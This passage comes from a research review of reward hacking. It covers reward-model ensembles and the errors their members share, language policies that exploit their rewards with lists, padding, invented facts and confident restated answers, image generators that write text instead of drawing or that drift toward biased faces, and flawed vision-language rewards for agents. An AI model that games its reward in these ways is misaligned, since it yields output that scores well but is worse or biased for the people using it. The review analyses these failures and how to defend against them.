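The difference was bigger under reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, where only the ensemble over pretraining seeds prevented most of the drop in answer quality. When the researchers lowered the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025 in the dialogue task with the smallest reward models, the larger reward model's score for the policy's answers fell from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble over fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.51 to 1.22 with an ensemble over pretraining seeds.

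### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles over pretraining seeds did not stop some kinds of reward hacking. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half of the answers with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. In a third task, the reward came from a classifier that checks whether a news summary is consistent with the article. The policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers with every member of the ensemble.

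These failures probably have different causes. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, so the reward models could have learned both cues from the labels. The failure in the news summaries could occur without any flaw in the backbone or the labels, because a summary that claims less is less likely to contradict the article.

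Lists are harder to explain, since they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Labelers may still have preferred lists when everything else was equal, or the reward models may have rewarded something that often accompanies lists, such as better organization. The backbone could also have encoded lists as a sign of quality.

The seed experiment cannot separate these explanations because the five pretraining runs shared an architecture, a training objective and a source of web text, and all the reward models for a task had the same labels. An error common to all the reward models could come from any of these shared factors.

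Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out mathematically why shared errors survive averaging. Suppose each of J reward models has an error c + u, where c is the same for all of them, u is independent for each one, and both vary from answer to answer. The error of the average then has variance

Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

Adding more reward models shrinks the second term but not the first. Their disagreement depends only on u, so it doesn't indicate the size of c, the error they share. No calculation from the scores alone can reveal this shared error, because it looks exactly like a real difference in quality. Finding it requires outside evidence, such as checked answers.

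If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reward models, the ensemble is worth

J / ( 1 + (J − 1) · ρ )

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, five reward models are worth about 1.5, and even an unlimited number is worth only 1.7. In one of their tests, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models counted for about 1.5. They measured errors against another learned reward model, however, whose own errors would look like errors shared by the other four, so the true figure could be higher.

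*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more optimistic result, proving that ensembles reduce reward hacking. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent random approximations of the true reward. Reward models that share a backbone or labels do not fit this assumption well, since they can all be wrong in the same direction.

Different backbones do not guarantee different errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade school math without giving it the correct answers. The reward came from asking language models "Is the answer correct?" and measuring how likely they were to reply "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then dropped sharply with longer training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to insist that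 this answer was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the replies of four models from different families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral), and accuracy still collapsed. The experiment used no preference labels, so they cannot be the cause. The result suggests that pretrained models from different developers share a tendency to agree with a confident assertion. But all four models received the same question, and one of them was the policy itself, so a different question or set of models might have preserved more accuracy.

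### Different backbones, different failures

Testing how the choice of backbone affects reward hacking requires running reinforcement learning with reward models from different families. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) did this with small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which comes from the same group as the forecasting study. They measured true quality as the average score of two much stronger reward models and used the same score to label the preference pairs, so wrong labels cannot explain any difference between the trained reward models and this measure. Two separate judge models agreed with the measure on about 86% of pairs.

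Both trained reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. Quality mostly leveled off rather than falling.

The policies failed in very different ways. The researchers asked them 300 factual questions and roughly 300 about things that do not exist, such as invented laws and novels.

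| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | none yet | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained with the Qwen reward model answered almost everything and made up details. Those trained with the Llama reward model mostly explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Neither reward model could check facts. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model scored the two about equally in the Qwen policy's answers. In the Llama policy's answers, it scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations higher, yet that policy still learned to avoid answering.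 A reward model's initial scores therefore only imperfectly predict what a policy will learn.

The effect of formatting also depended on the reward model. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned reward when a Qwen policy was trained with the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Answers grew longer with both reward models. With the Llama reward model, the Qwen policy's answers went from 218 to 847 tokens, even though the shorter answer had been preferred in 55.6% of the preference pairs. Longer answers from this policy also scored slightly higher on quality, so not all of the added length was padding.

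Sycophancy did not grow. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not an answer agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, although the measure of quality was much lower for answers that did. This error had little effect because, under the formula for the best policy, optimization does not favor either a good or a bad answer when their scores are equal. Sycophancy could grow with the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, some of which favored wrong suggestions more than half of the time.

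These results are good evidence that equally accurate reward models can produce different failures, but weaker evidence that the backbone causes the difference. Wang and colleagues matched the accuracies by training the Qwen reward model on 3,000 pairs and the Llama one on 20,000. They also used only one reward model from each family in reinforcement learning, and the seed experiments show that one trained with a different seed could have behaved differently.

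When the researchers used best-of-64 sampling with reward models from three families, the share of the gain in reward score with no matching gain in quality fell from 42% for models trained on 5,000 preference pairs to 17% for those trained on 80,000. This fits the earlier finding that more preference data gradually corrects a reward model's reliance on spurious cues.

They also tried an ensemble of two reward models from different families, using the lower score as the reward. Judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of the starting policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% with a single reward model. A length penalty did no better.

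### When the reward model and the policy come from different lines

Wang and colleagues found no sign that a policy exploits a reward model more easily when both have the same backbone, though they could share blind spots. Reward models did score answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but the share of unearned reward differed by an estimated 0.2 percentage points between matched and unmatched families, with a margin of about 10 points either way. A bonus that is the same for everything a policy writes cancels in the formula, so it doesn't change the policy.

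Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch made reinforcement learning less useful, a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The table shows four of the reward models they used to train their Tulu policy, which started with an average score of 54.1. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Reward model's backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
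|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The Llama-based reward model was best at judging answers and at picking the best of 16, but it barely improved the policy. A Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score 23 points lower raised the policy's average by about 6 points. Training the reward model only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those in reinforcement learning, also led to worse results. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap between the Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models. Four other sets of benchmark scores predicted that gap equally poorly.

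Best-of-16 may hide the problem because it only chooses among answers sampled from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward new answers, on which the Llama-based reward model could be less reliable.

Another possible reason is that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves. A policy learns from differences between the rewards of its answers. If a reward model gives nearly all of them the same score, the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. The same reward model may give another policy's answers scores that differ much more. It is not known whether this explains the Tulu results, because the proof uses specially constructed reward models and policies.

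The two studies may not conflict. The mismatch that Malik and colleagues found is in the training after pretraining, while Wang and colleagues built their reward models directly on pretrained models. Wang and colleagues also trained them on equal shares of answers from every family, so their training data covered all the policies' writing. In addition, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the reward was unearned, while Malik and colleagues measured performance on tasks. To avoid the mismatch, a developer can follow Malik and colleagues' advice and apply a good reward model's training recipe to a backbone from the policy's own line, rather than use the finished reward model with the highest benchmark score.

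## What do image reward models miss, and how do image generators exploit it?

Image reward models often miss distorted objects, wrong counts and ignored details of the prompt, and several overrate vivid color and attractive faces. An image generator trained on such a reward model can raise its score while its pictures get worse. CLIP is the backbone of many of these reward models and probably contributes to some of the errors. But reward models with other backbones also miss distortions, and the preference for attractive faces seems to come mainly from human labels.

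### What CLIP learns from captions

CLIP learns by matching images with captions in large batches. Write vᵢ for the vector of image i and cⱼ for the vector of caption j. The loss for image i is

−log( exp( cos(vᵢ, cᵢ) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(vᵢ, cⱼ) / τ ) ),

where the sum runs over every caption in the batch, and τ is a small number that makes differences between cosines count for more. A second term does the same for each caption over all the images.

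This loss favors whatever separates the right caption from the others in the batch. Suppose a photo shows six turtles and none of the other 999 captions mentions turtles. If recognizing turtles raises the right caption's cosine similarity 0.1 above the rest and τ is 0.01, the loss is 0.04, compared with 6.9 for guessing. Counting the turtles or checking that each one has four legs could hardly lower it further. Reading is more useful, because captions often repeat the words on a sign or label in the picture.

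### Rewards built on CLIP and other models

The best-known image reward models differ in their backbones and in the human judgments they were trained on. The table draws on descriptions by Hong and colleagues and on *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| Reward | Backbone | Human judgments of quality |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP, unchanged | None |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | CLIP, frozen, with a linear head | 176,000 ratings from 1 to 10 |
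| PickScore | CLIP, fine-tuned | Anonymous web users' choices between images made from their own prompts |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, fine-tuned | Rankings by image quality first and match to the prompt second |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-text model | Rankings, after separate ratings for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| VQAScore | Vision-language model | None |

CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 all compare one vector for the whole image with one for the whole prompt, so a detail missing from the image vector cannot affect the score. The LAION predictor does not receive the prompt, so it cannot penalize a beautiful image for showing the wrong thing. ImageReward combines image and text features through cross-attention, which lets individual words in the prompt attend to different parts of the image.

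Newer rewards often use vision-language models. VQAScore is the probability that such a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model fine-tuned to write out a score. These rewards can process the prompt in more detail, but many vision-language models contain an image encoder trained the same way as CLIP, so the rewards may inherit some of CLIP's flaws.

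### Written words as evidence of content

CLIP tends to treat a word written in a picture as evidence of what the picture shows. Goh and colleagues described this weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), and researchers call attempts to exploit it typographic attacks.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku et al., 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Models like CLIP had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. One of OpenAI's CLIP models chose the object 99.2% of the time when the researchers covered the word, but only 33.9% of the time when the word was visible, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Across 99 such models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

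The training data made a large difference. Versions of one architecture trained on ten datasets chose the object between 68.4% and 91.8% of the time. Some of the versions that did well may simply have been worse at reading text.

### The generator that wrote the number

An image generator can learn to exploit this kind of error. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into an image through a series of denoising steps. They used 50 steps and treated each one as an action. Each step draws the next version of the image from a bell curve around the model's prediction, so its probability is easy to calculate. Training makes the steps that led to high-reward images more likely.

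One reward used LLaVA, a vision-language model that connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model. LLaVA described each generated image, and the reward was the similarity between this description and the prompt. This worked well for prompts about animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The generator improved even on some prompts that it had never drawn correctly before training, such as a dolphin riding a bike.

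When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Black and colleagues give this as an example of reward hacking but do not report how often it happened.

They blame deficiencies in the vision-language model but did not test whether the CLIP encoder or the language model was responsible. The encoder is a plausible cause, because the LLaVA versions that Westerhoff and colleagues tested all use the CLIP model with 33.9% accuracy. But LLaVA chose the object about 58% of the time with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 84.9% of the time with 34 billion. An 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3 chose it only 39.5% of the time. Since the encoder was the same, the differences must come from the language model or from how the developers trained the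 two together.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* that the encoder is not at fault. In their examples, CLIP mistook a cat for a dog when the picture contained the word "dog" and the only options were "cat" and "dog", but it answered correctly when the options also included a cat with the word "dog" written on it. The image vector therefore contained both the animal and the word. More detailed prompts also helped vision-language models, reducing their average loss of accuracy from 42.1 to 13.9 percentage points.

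That shows the encoder keeps the information, but it doesn't make CLIP safe as a reward. CLIPScore compares the image only with the user's prompt, with no second option to account for the written word. Writing "dog" on a picture of a cat could therefore still raise the score for the prompt "a dog".

The CLIP encoder is thus a possible but unproven cause in the turtle example. LLaVA may also have been unable to count eight turtles reliably, which would have made the written number the clearest evidence in the picture.

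### What one generator learned from different rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a model that can both interpret and generate images, on several rewards to see which errors each would encourage. They used versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. One reward was HPS. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checked whether the requested objects were present. A third, called ORM, was a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They also combined HPS with the detector. Most runs lasted about 3,000 training steps.

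Each reward mainly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score, but the generator got worse at including the right objects in the right arrangement. Training on the detector or ORM improved object scores but lowered scores for aesthetics and human preference. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which none of the runs used as a reward, showed no consistent improvement.

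HPS training led to oversaturated color and striking backgrounds. In the smaller model, most of the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of this training. The detector and ORM led to plain scenes with the objects in the center. Adding the detector to HPS made training more stable, but the colors remained unrealistic.

Distorted objects appeared under every reward. Examples include bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. Such a picture can still be colorful and contain everything mentioned in the prompt, so none of these rewards does much to discourage it.

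### Do the rewards notice distortions?

To test this, Hong and colleagues put together 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but human judges had found visible artifacts, such as distorted objects, in only one. A reward earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
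| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would score 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.035. HPS is within this margin, so it may be unable to detect the artifacts at all. The LAION score is more than two standard errors below 0.50, which suggests that it favors the flawed images, perhaps because they tend to be more colorful or dramatic.

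ORM, the detector and UnifiedReward were right 74% to 78% of the time when they gave the two images different scores, but ORM and the detector gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. In training, the generator loses no reward by distorting the object when the scores are tied.

These results limit how much of the problem one can blame on CLIP. Grounding DINO is an object detector, and DeQA, ORM and UnifiedReward are vision-language models, yet all of them often fail to penalize artifacts. Some may contain encoders trained like CLIP, so they may not be fully independent of it. But a simpler explanation for all four is that their training never required them to check whether an object is properly formed.

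### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward, the researchers' own reward, is the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a prompt refined to detect flawed images. The first prompt asked whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. A language model was then shown images that Qwen had misjudged and proposed better wordings, and the procedure kept the wordings that best separated clean from flawed images. The final prompt lists things to look for, such as odd lighting and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

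This tuning used about 200 labeled images. Hong and colleagues do not say whether any of them were also among the 202 test pairs, and they describe no held-out set. If the images overlap, the accuracy of 0.80 is probably somewhat too high, because the procedure selected wording that worked on some of the test images. The other rewards in the table had no such advantage. Overlap could not have inflated the result as much as it might for a fine-tuned model, because the tuning changed only the question, not the model's weights.

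Better evidence comes from adding ArtifactReward to the training of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o rated the realism of images that the trained model generated from prompts in WISE, a separate benchmark.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | | 0.55 | |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
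| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Realism improved in every comparison. Aesthetic ratings mostly fell when HPS was part of the reward, for example from 0.61 to 0.55 in the 1B model, as expected if the images became less saturated. The original problem also looks less uniform in the table, since all of the ordinary rewards made the small model's initially poor images more realistic, while HPS and the detector made the larger model's images less realistic. However, the judge was another vision-language model and could have missed some distortions.

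### Attractive faces

Attractive faces also skew image reward models, and the most likely source of this error is human labels. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank faces and rate how attractive each one was. Participants were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The researchers then compared only the real photographs, which should all be equally realistic. People tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

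The researchers next edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken each of 40 features, one at a time, and correlated the strength of the edit with the reward. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any feature for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), the newer HPSv3 (0.52) and another preference reward, MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30) and was not in the top five for plain CLIP or the LAION predictor.

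PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so the contrast with plain CLIP suggests that preference training created the bias. This is stronger evidence about the labels than most studies of language reward models provide. The backbone may still matter, because every picture had the same caption, "a photo of a face", and CLIP could encode attractiveness clearly without linking it to those words. Preference training would then only need to give weight to a feature CLIP already had.

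The LAION predictor is a weaker control than plain CLIP because it learned from human ratings, although Mannering and colleagues treat it as a reward without human preference data. Its fifth-strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.31, so its correlation with attractiveness could have been as high as ImageReward's.

The wording of the labeling instructions may explain why ImageReward was less biased than the others. Its annotators judged images on their match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, whereas the users who labeled PickScore's data were asked to click the image they personally preferred. With detailed captions written by a language model, ImageReward's scores no longer correlated with attractiveness, but those of the other preference rewards still did.

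The bias can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted generators with "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, a method that raises the reward by adjusting the starting noise without changing the generator's weights. After 20 steps with HPSv2.1, a separate classifier's estimate of the attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure both how well an image matches its prompt and how good it looks, but its score rose as the match got worse.

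### Race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues used the same method to study demographic bias. They searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for instance, an Asian woman in response to a neutral prompt about a doctor. Then they adjusted the noise to maximize a reward and checked whether the person's apparent race changed. With CLIP as the reward, 36.2% of non-White people became White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 89.2% for HPS. White people almost always stayed White.

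The CLIP result suggests that part of the bias existed before anyone collected preferences. The figure for HPS, a fine-tuned CLIP model, is much larger, which suggests that preference training adds to the bias. But the rewards have different scales, so the same number of steps may have a larger effect with one reward than with another.

The images could also have drifted back to what the generator normally draws, since the researchers had to search for noise that produced the less common groups. They partly addressed this by minimizing the reward instead. More of the non-White people then kept their apparent race, so the direction of the reward mattered. A more serious limitation is that they used CLIP to classify race, because optimizing a CLIP-based reward could change CLIP's classification more than it changes what a person would see.

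Optimizing for PickScore made images more sexualized, especially images of women. The share that a separate classifier flagged as unsuitable for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men. The anonymous web users who provided PickScore's training data are a plausible source of this bias, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers also scored existing sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for negative prompts, such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked them highest for positive prompts but low for negative ones. For occupations, the higher-scoring gender tended to be the one more common in that job in US labor statistics. CLIP and VQAScore involve no preference labels, so their biases must come from other training data. *From Preferences to Prejudice*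 (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases from preference datasets into the reward models trained on them.

### Artistic style

Image rewards also favor certain styles. When Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the LAION aesthetic score, its pictures of animals changed from natural-looking to artistic. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artworks, so the labels alone can explain the shift. Training with LLaVA made the images more like cartoons. The researchers suggest that LLaVA may recognize cartoons more easily, or that the generator had mostly seen cartoons of animals doing human activities.

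A reward model that prefers polished images makes errors when the user wants something else. Mannering and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which reward models gave lower rewards to abstract art and unhappy facial expressions. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimized for HPSv3 that looks appealing and scores highly but violates details of the prompt.

### How group comparison magnifies small errors

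Many recent image generators are trained with Flow-GRPO or similar methods, which can magnify small errors in a reward. The generator produces a group of images for each prompt, and training makes an image likelier or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = ( r − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group.

Because of the division, only the relative spacing of the rewards matters. Four images with rewards of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get the same advantages as four images with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the images are equally good and the last one is just a little more colorful, training pushes toward color as strongly as it would toward a real improvement.

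*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an illusory advantage. To reduce it, the method uses a reward model to compare the images in pairs and replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats. Small random fluctuations in the scores then matter less. But a consistent bias would remain, because a reward model that always picks the more colorful image would still give the most colorful one the highest win rate.

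### Guarding a large system against known hacks

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard based on people's votes between AI outputs. Arena built a reward model on the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on about 5 million votes. The team slightly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added noise, so that the reward model would depend less on these properties. They then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters.

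This reward alone was not enough. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, the trained generator's images beat the original's only 50.7% of the time, and they matched the prompt less well as training went on. For a second generator, Ideogram 4, the win rate was 26.6%. Ban and colleagues think that a single score lets better appearance make up for missing content.

They therefore added two rewards based on checklists of yes-or-no questions. The first is for including everything in the prompt. The second is for avoiding unwanted additions, and it applies only when the prompt leaves little room for invention. With these rewards, the win rate on FLUX.2-dev rose to 64.2%. The same training with a reward model based on only 10,000 votes reached 53.7%, so more votes also helped.

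The researchers then examined 205 failures and found two recurring hacks. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it turned requested illustrations into photorealistic images. They wrote a detector for each. The text detector uses a single image. Style drift is hard to detect from one image, so the style detector compares the image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, and it does this in both orders. A separate step determines whether a detector applies, so a user who asks for a photograph can still get one.

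The detectors work as vetoes. Let z be the preference reward after normalization, so that 0 is average, and let v be 1 if a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise. The generator receives

z − v · max(z, 0).

If an image has garbled text, the veto lowers a preference reward of 1.5 to 0 but leaves a reward of −0.8 unchanged. Avoiding the hack earns no bonus, so the generator gains nothing by optimizing for the detector's verdict. The win rate was 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% when the researchers instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward.

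Even so, the version with vetoes did no better overall than the one without detectors, which had reached 64.2%. It won more often because of clean text and a better match to the prompt, but it also lost clearly to the original generator on more prompts (234 compared with 204). Averaging the weights of the two versions gave the best result, 66.0%. These figures come from single training runs, so the small differences between them could be due to chance.

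Human voters on the leaderboard also preferred the trained generators. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1133 to 1190 without detectors and to 1202 (with a margin of about 13 points) with the averaged weights. The voters did not rate the version with vetoes by itself, so their votes don't measure how much the detectors helped.

The detectors also cover only hacks that people have already found. They run on Qwen3.6-27B, which is also the reward model's backbone, so the detectors and the reward model may miss the same flaws. Neither detector looks for errors that come from the voters. Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard with the rankings from their study, and attractive AI-generated faces beat less attractive real photographs by about 124 Elo points. When the real faces were more attractive, they beat the AI-generated ones by only about 12. A generator could therefore climb such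 a leaderboard partly by drawing better-looking people, and a reward model trained on the votes would reward it for doing so.

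## What goes wrong when vision-language models reward agents and written answers?

Vision-language rewards for agents often err by counting a failure as a success. An agent can then earn reward without finishing its task, and further training makes this more likely. Reward models for written answers about images can instead learn to judge an answer by its wording and barely use the image. Much of this weakness comes from preference data. Rewards for agents are often built without preference labels, and in those cases their errors must come from the pretrained model, other training data, or the rule that turns the model's output into a reward.

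### Turning a goal into a reward

An agent in a game, a simulator or a robot's workspace needs a signal that shows whether it has reached its goal. Programmers can write a separate check for every task, or they can use a vision-language model, which needs only a description of the goal.

The simplest method works like CLIPScore, with the latest camera frame as the image and the goal's description as the caption. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, made this stricter by comparing the goal with other goals. For a frame o and a goal g, they calculated

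p = exp( cos(o, g) / τ ) / Σ exp( cos(o, g′) / τ ),

where the sum runs over a fixed list of goals that includes g, and τ has the same role as in CLIP's training loss. The agent gets a reward of 1 when p exceeds a threshold, and the episode ends there. Suppose a frame has a cosine of 0.30 with "a red cup" and 0.29 with "a blue cup". The raw cosines would reward both goals almost equally. If these are the only two goals and τ is 0.01, p is 73% for the red cup, so a threshold of 90% would withhold the reward until the frame matches that description more clearly.

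Other developers show a video or a series of screenshots to a vision-language model that answers in text, and ask it whether the agent completed the task or how far the agent got.

### Rewards for falling off a cliff

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP-based rewards in three difficult games. The agents had to follow step-by-step written instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". Because the games don't look like photographs, the researchers first fine-tuned CLIP on successful runs paired with matching instructions.

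They then altered matching pairs to see whether the scores dropped. They played runs backward and negated instructions ("do not climb down the ladder"). They also joined two runs and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the runs or the instructions, or left one out. The scores stayed high, even though the fine-tuning had included similar altered pairs as negative examples. This fits CLIP's original training, in which word order and negation rarely help distinguish captions. But leaving out one instruction is a poor test, because an agent that does both tasks has still done the one that remains.

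During training, agents received reward in many places far from the goal. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the task was to take a key and leave the room, they received reward for falling off cliffs. The table compares two CLIP-based rewards, Pixl2R and ELLM-, against a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The scores combine success rates across subtasks, and higher is better.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
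|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

The CLIP-based rewards did no better than no extra reward, and often did much worse. CLIP was not the only cause. In Crafter, a survival game, the fixed instructions did not cover what to do when zombies attack. In Minigrid, where agents visit objects in a set order, the rewards also missed many real successes.

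### Why false positives did more harm

Huang and colleagues used the internal data of Montezuma's Revenge to build rewards with known flaws, so that they could separate the two kinds of error. All the agents in this table also had a novelty bonus. The last column measures how much reward each agent collected throughout training, so agents that learn faster score higher.

| Instruction reward | Reached the exit | Reward over training |
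|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for later steps before earlier ones | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When the reward did not depend on the order of the steps, the agent kept walking toward the door without fetching the key that opens it. Completing every step would still have earned the maximum reward, but the agent rarely completed them all.

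An agent with no instruction reward still always reached the exit, although it missed every reward it should have received for following instructions. In another test, removing some correct rewards also did less harm than adding small false ones. This is probably because a false reward repeatedly draws the agent toward it, while a missing reward only removes a chance to learn. Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on a bound on how far an agent falls short of the best policy. The bound counts underestimates of reward along the best policy's path, which is fixed, and overestimates along the agent's own path, which shifts toward whatever is rewarded.

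Missing rewards are this harmless only if the agent has something else to guide it. Without the novelty bonus, agents with a perfect instruction reward always reached the exit, but agents with no instruction reward never did.

### Why CLIP did better elsewhere

Baumli and colleagues got much better results from CLIP without any fine-tuning. CLIP provided the only reward for their agents, which found, lifted and moved objects in a simulated home and opened apps on a simulated phone. True success rose along with this reward. Enlarging the backbone from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate and the agents more successful. The researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget, though longer training could still have led to it.

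Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. A single frame can show that an app is open, but not that an agent touched three objects in the right order. Simulated rooms and phone screens also resemble CLIP's training images more than the games do. The reward rules differed too. Baumli and colleagues compared each goal with alternative goals, rewarded the agent once and ended the episode. In the games, the agent could keep collecting reward for one instruction up to a cap.

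Neither study varied all of these one at a time, but Huang and colleagues tested a stricter reward rule. When Pixl2R gave a reward only once per instruction, and only above a high threshold, its score in Minigrid rose from 12.4 to 31.2. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score barely changed, going from 0.142 to 0.137. So the reward rule explains part of the problem, at least in Minigrid.

The studies also used different tests, and a reward could pass one and fail the other. Baumli and colleagues checked whether true success rose along with the reward, while Huang and colleagues checked whether the reward beat a novelty bonus.

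CLIP's training on captions affected even the successful rewards. For the phone tasks, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better as a goal than "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because captions describe what a picture shows and are rarely commands.

### Robots

More recent vision-language models can judge a video of a whole run, but they often mistake failed runs for successful ones. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm's policy on imagined runs that a video model generated and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL judged successful. When asked for a direct yes or no on 40 hand-labeled runs, Qwen3-VL accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes. The researchers therefore accepted a run only if Qwen3-VL gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives.

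False positives matter most while a policy is still weak. Before this training, the robot drew a complete circle in 22% of attempts. At the direct answers' error rates, about 70% of the runs accepted at that stage would be failures. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, about 7% of accepted runs would be failures.

Two rounds of the full method raised average success on five tasks from 46% to 86.8%, while training on real successes alone reached 75.2%. But Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the 0.8 threshold, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed.

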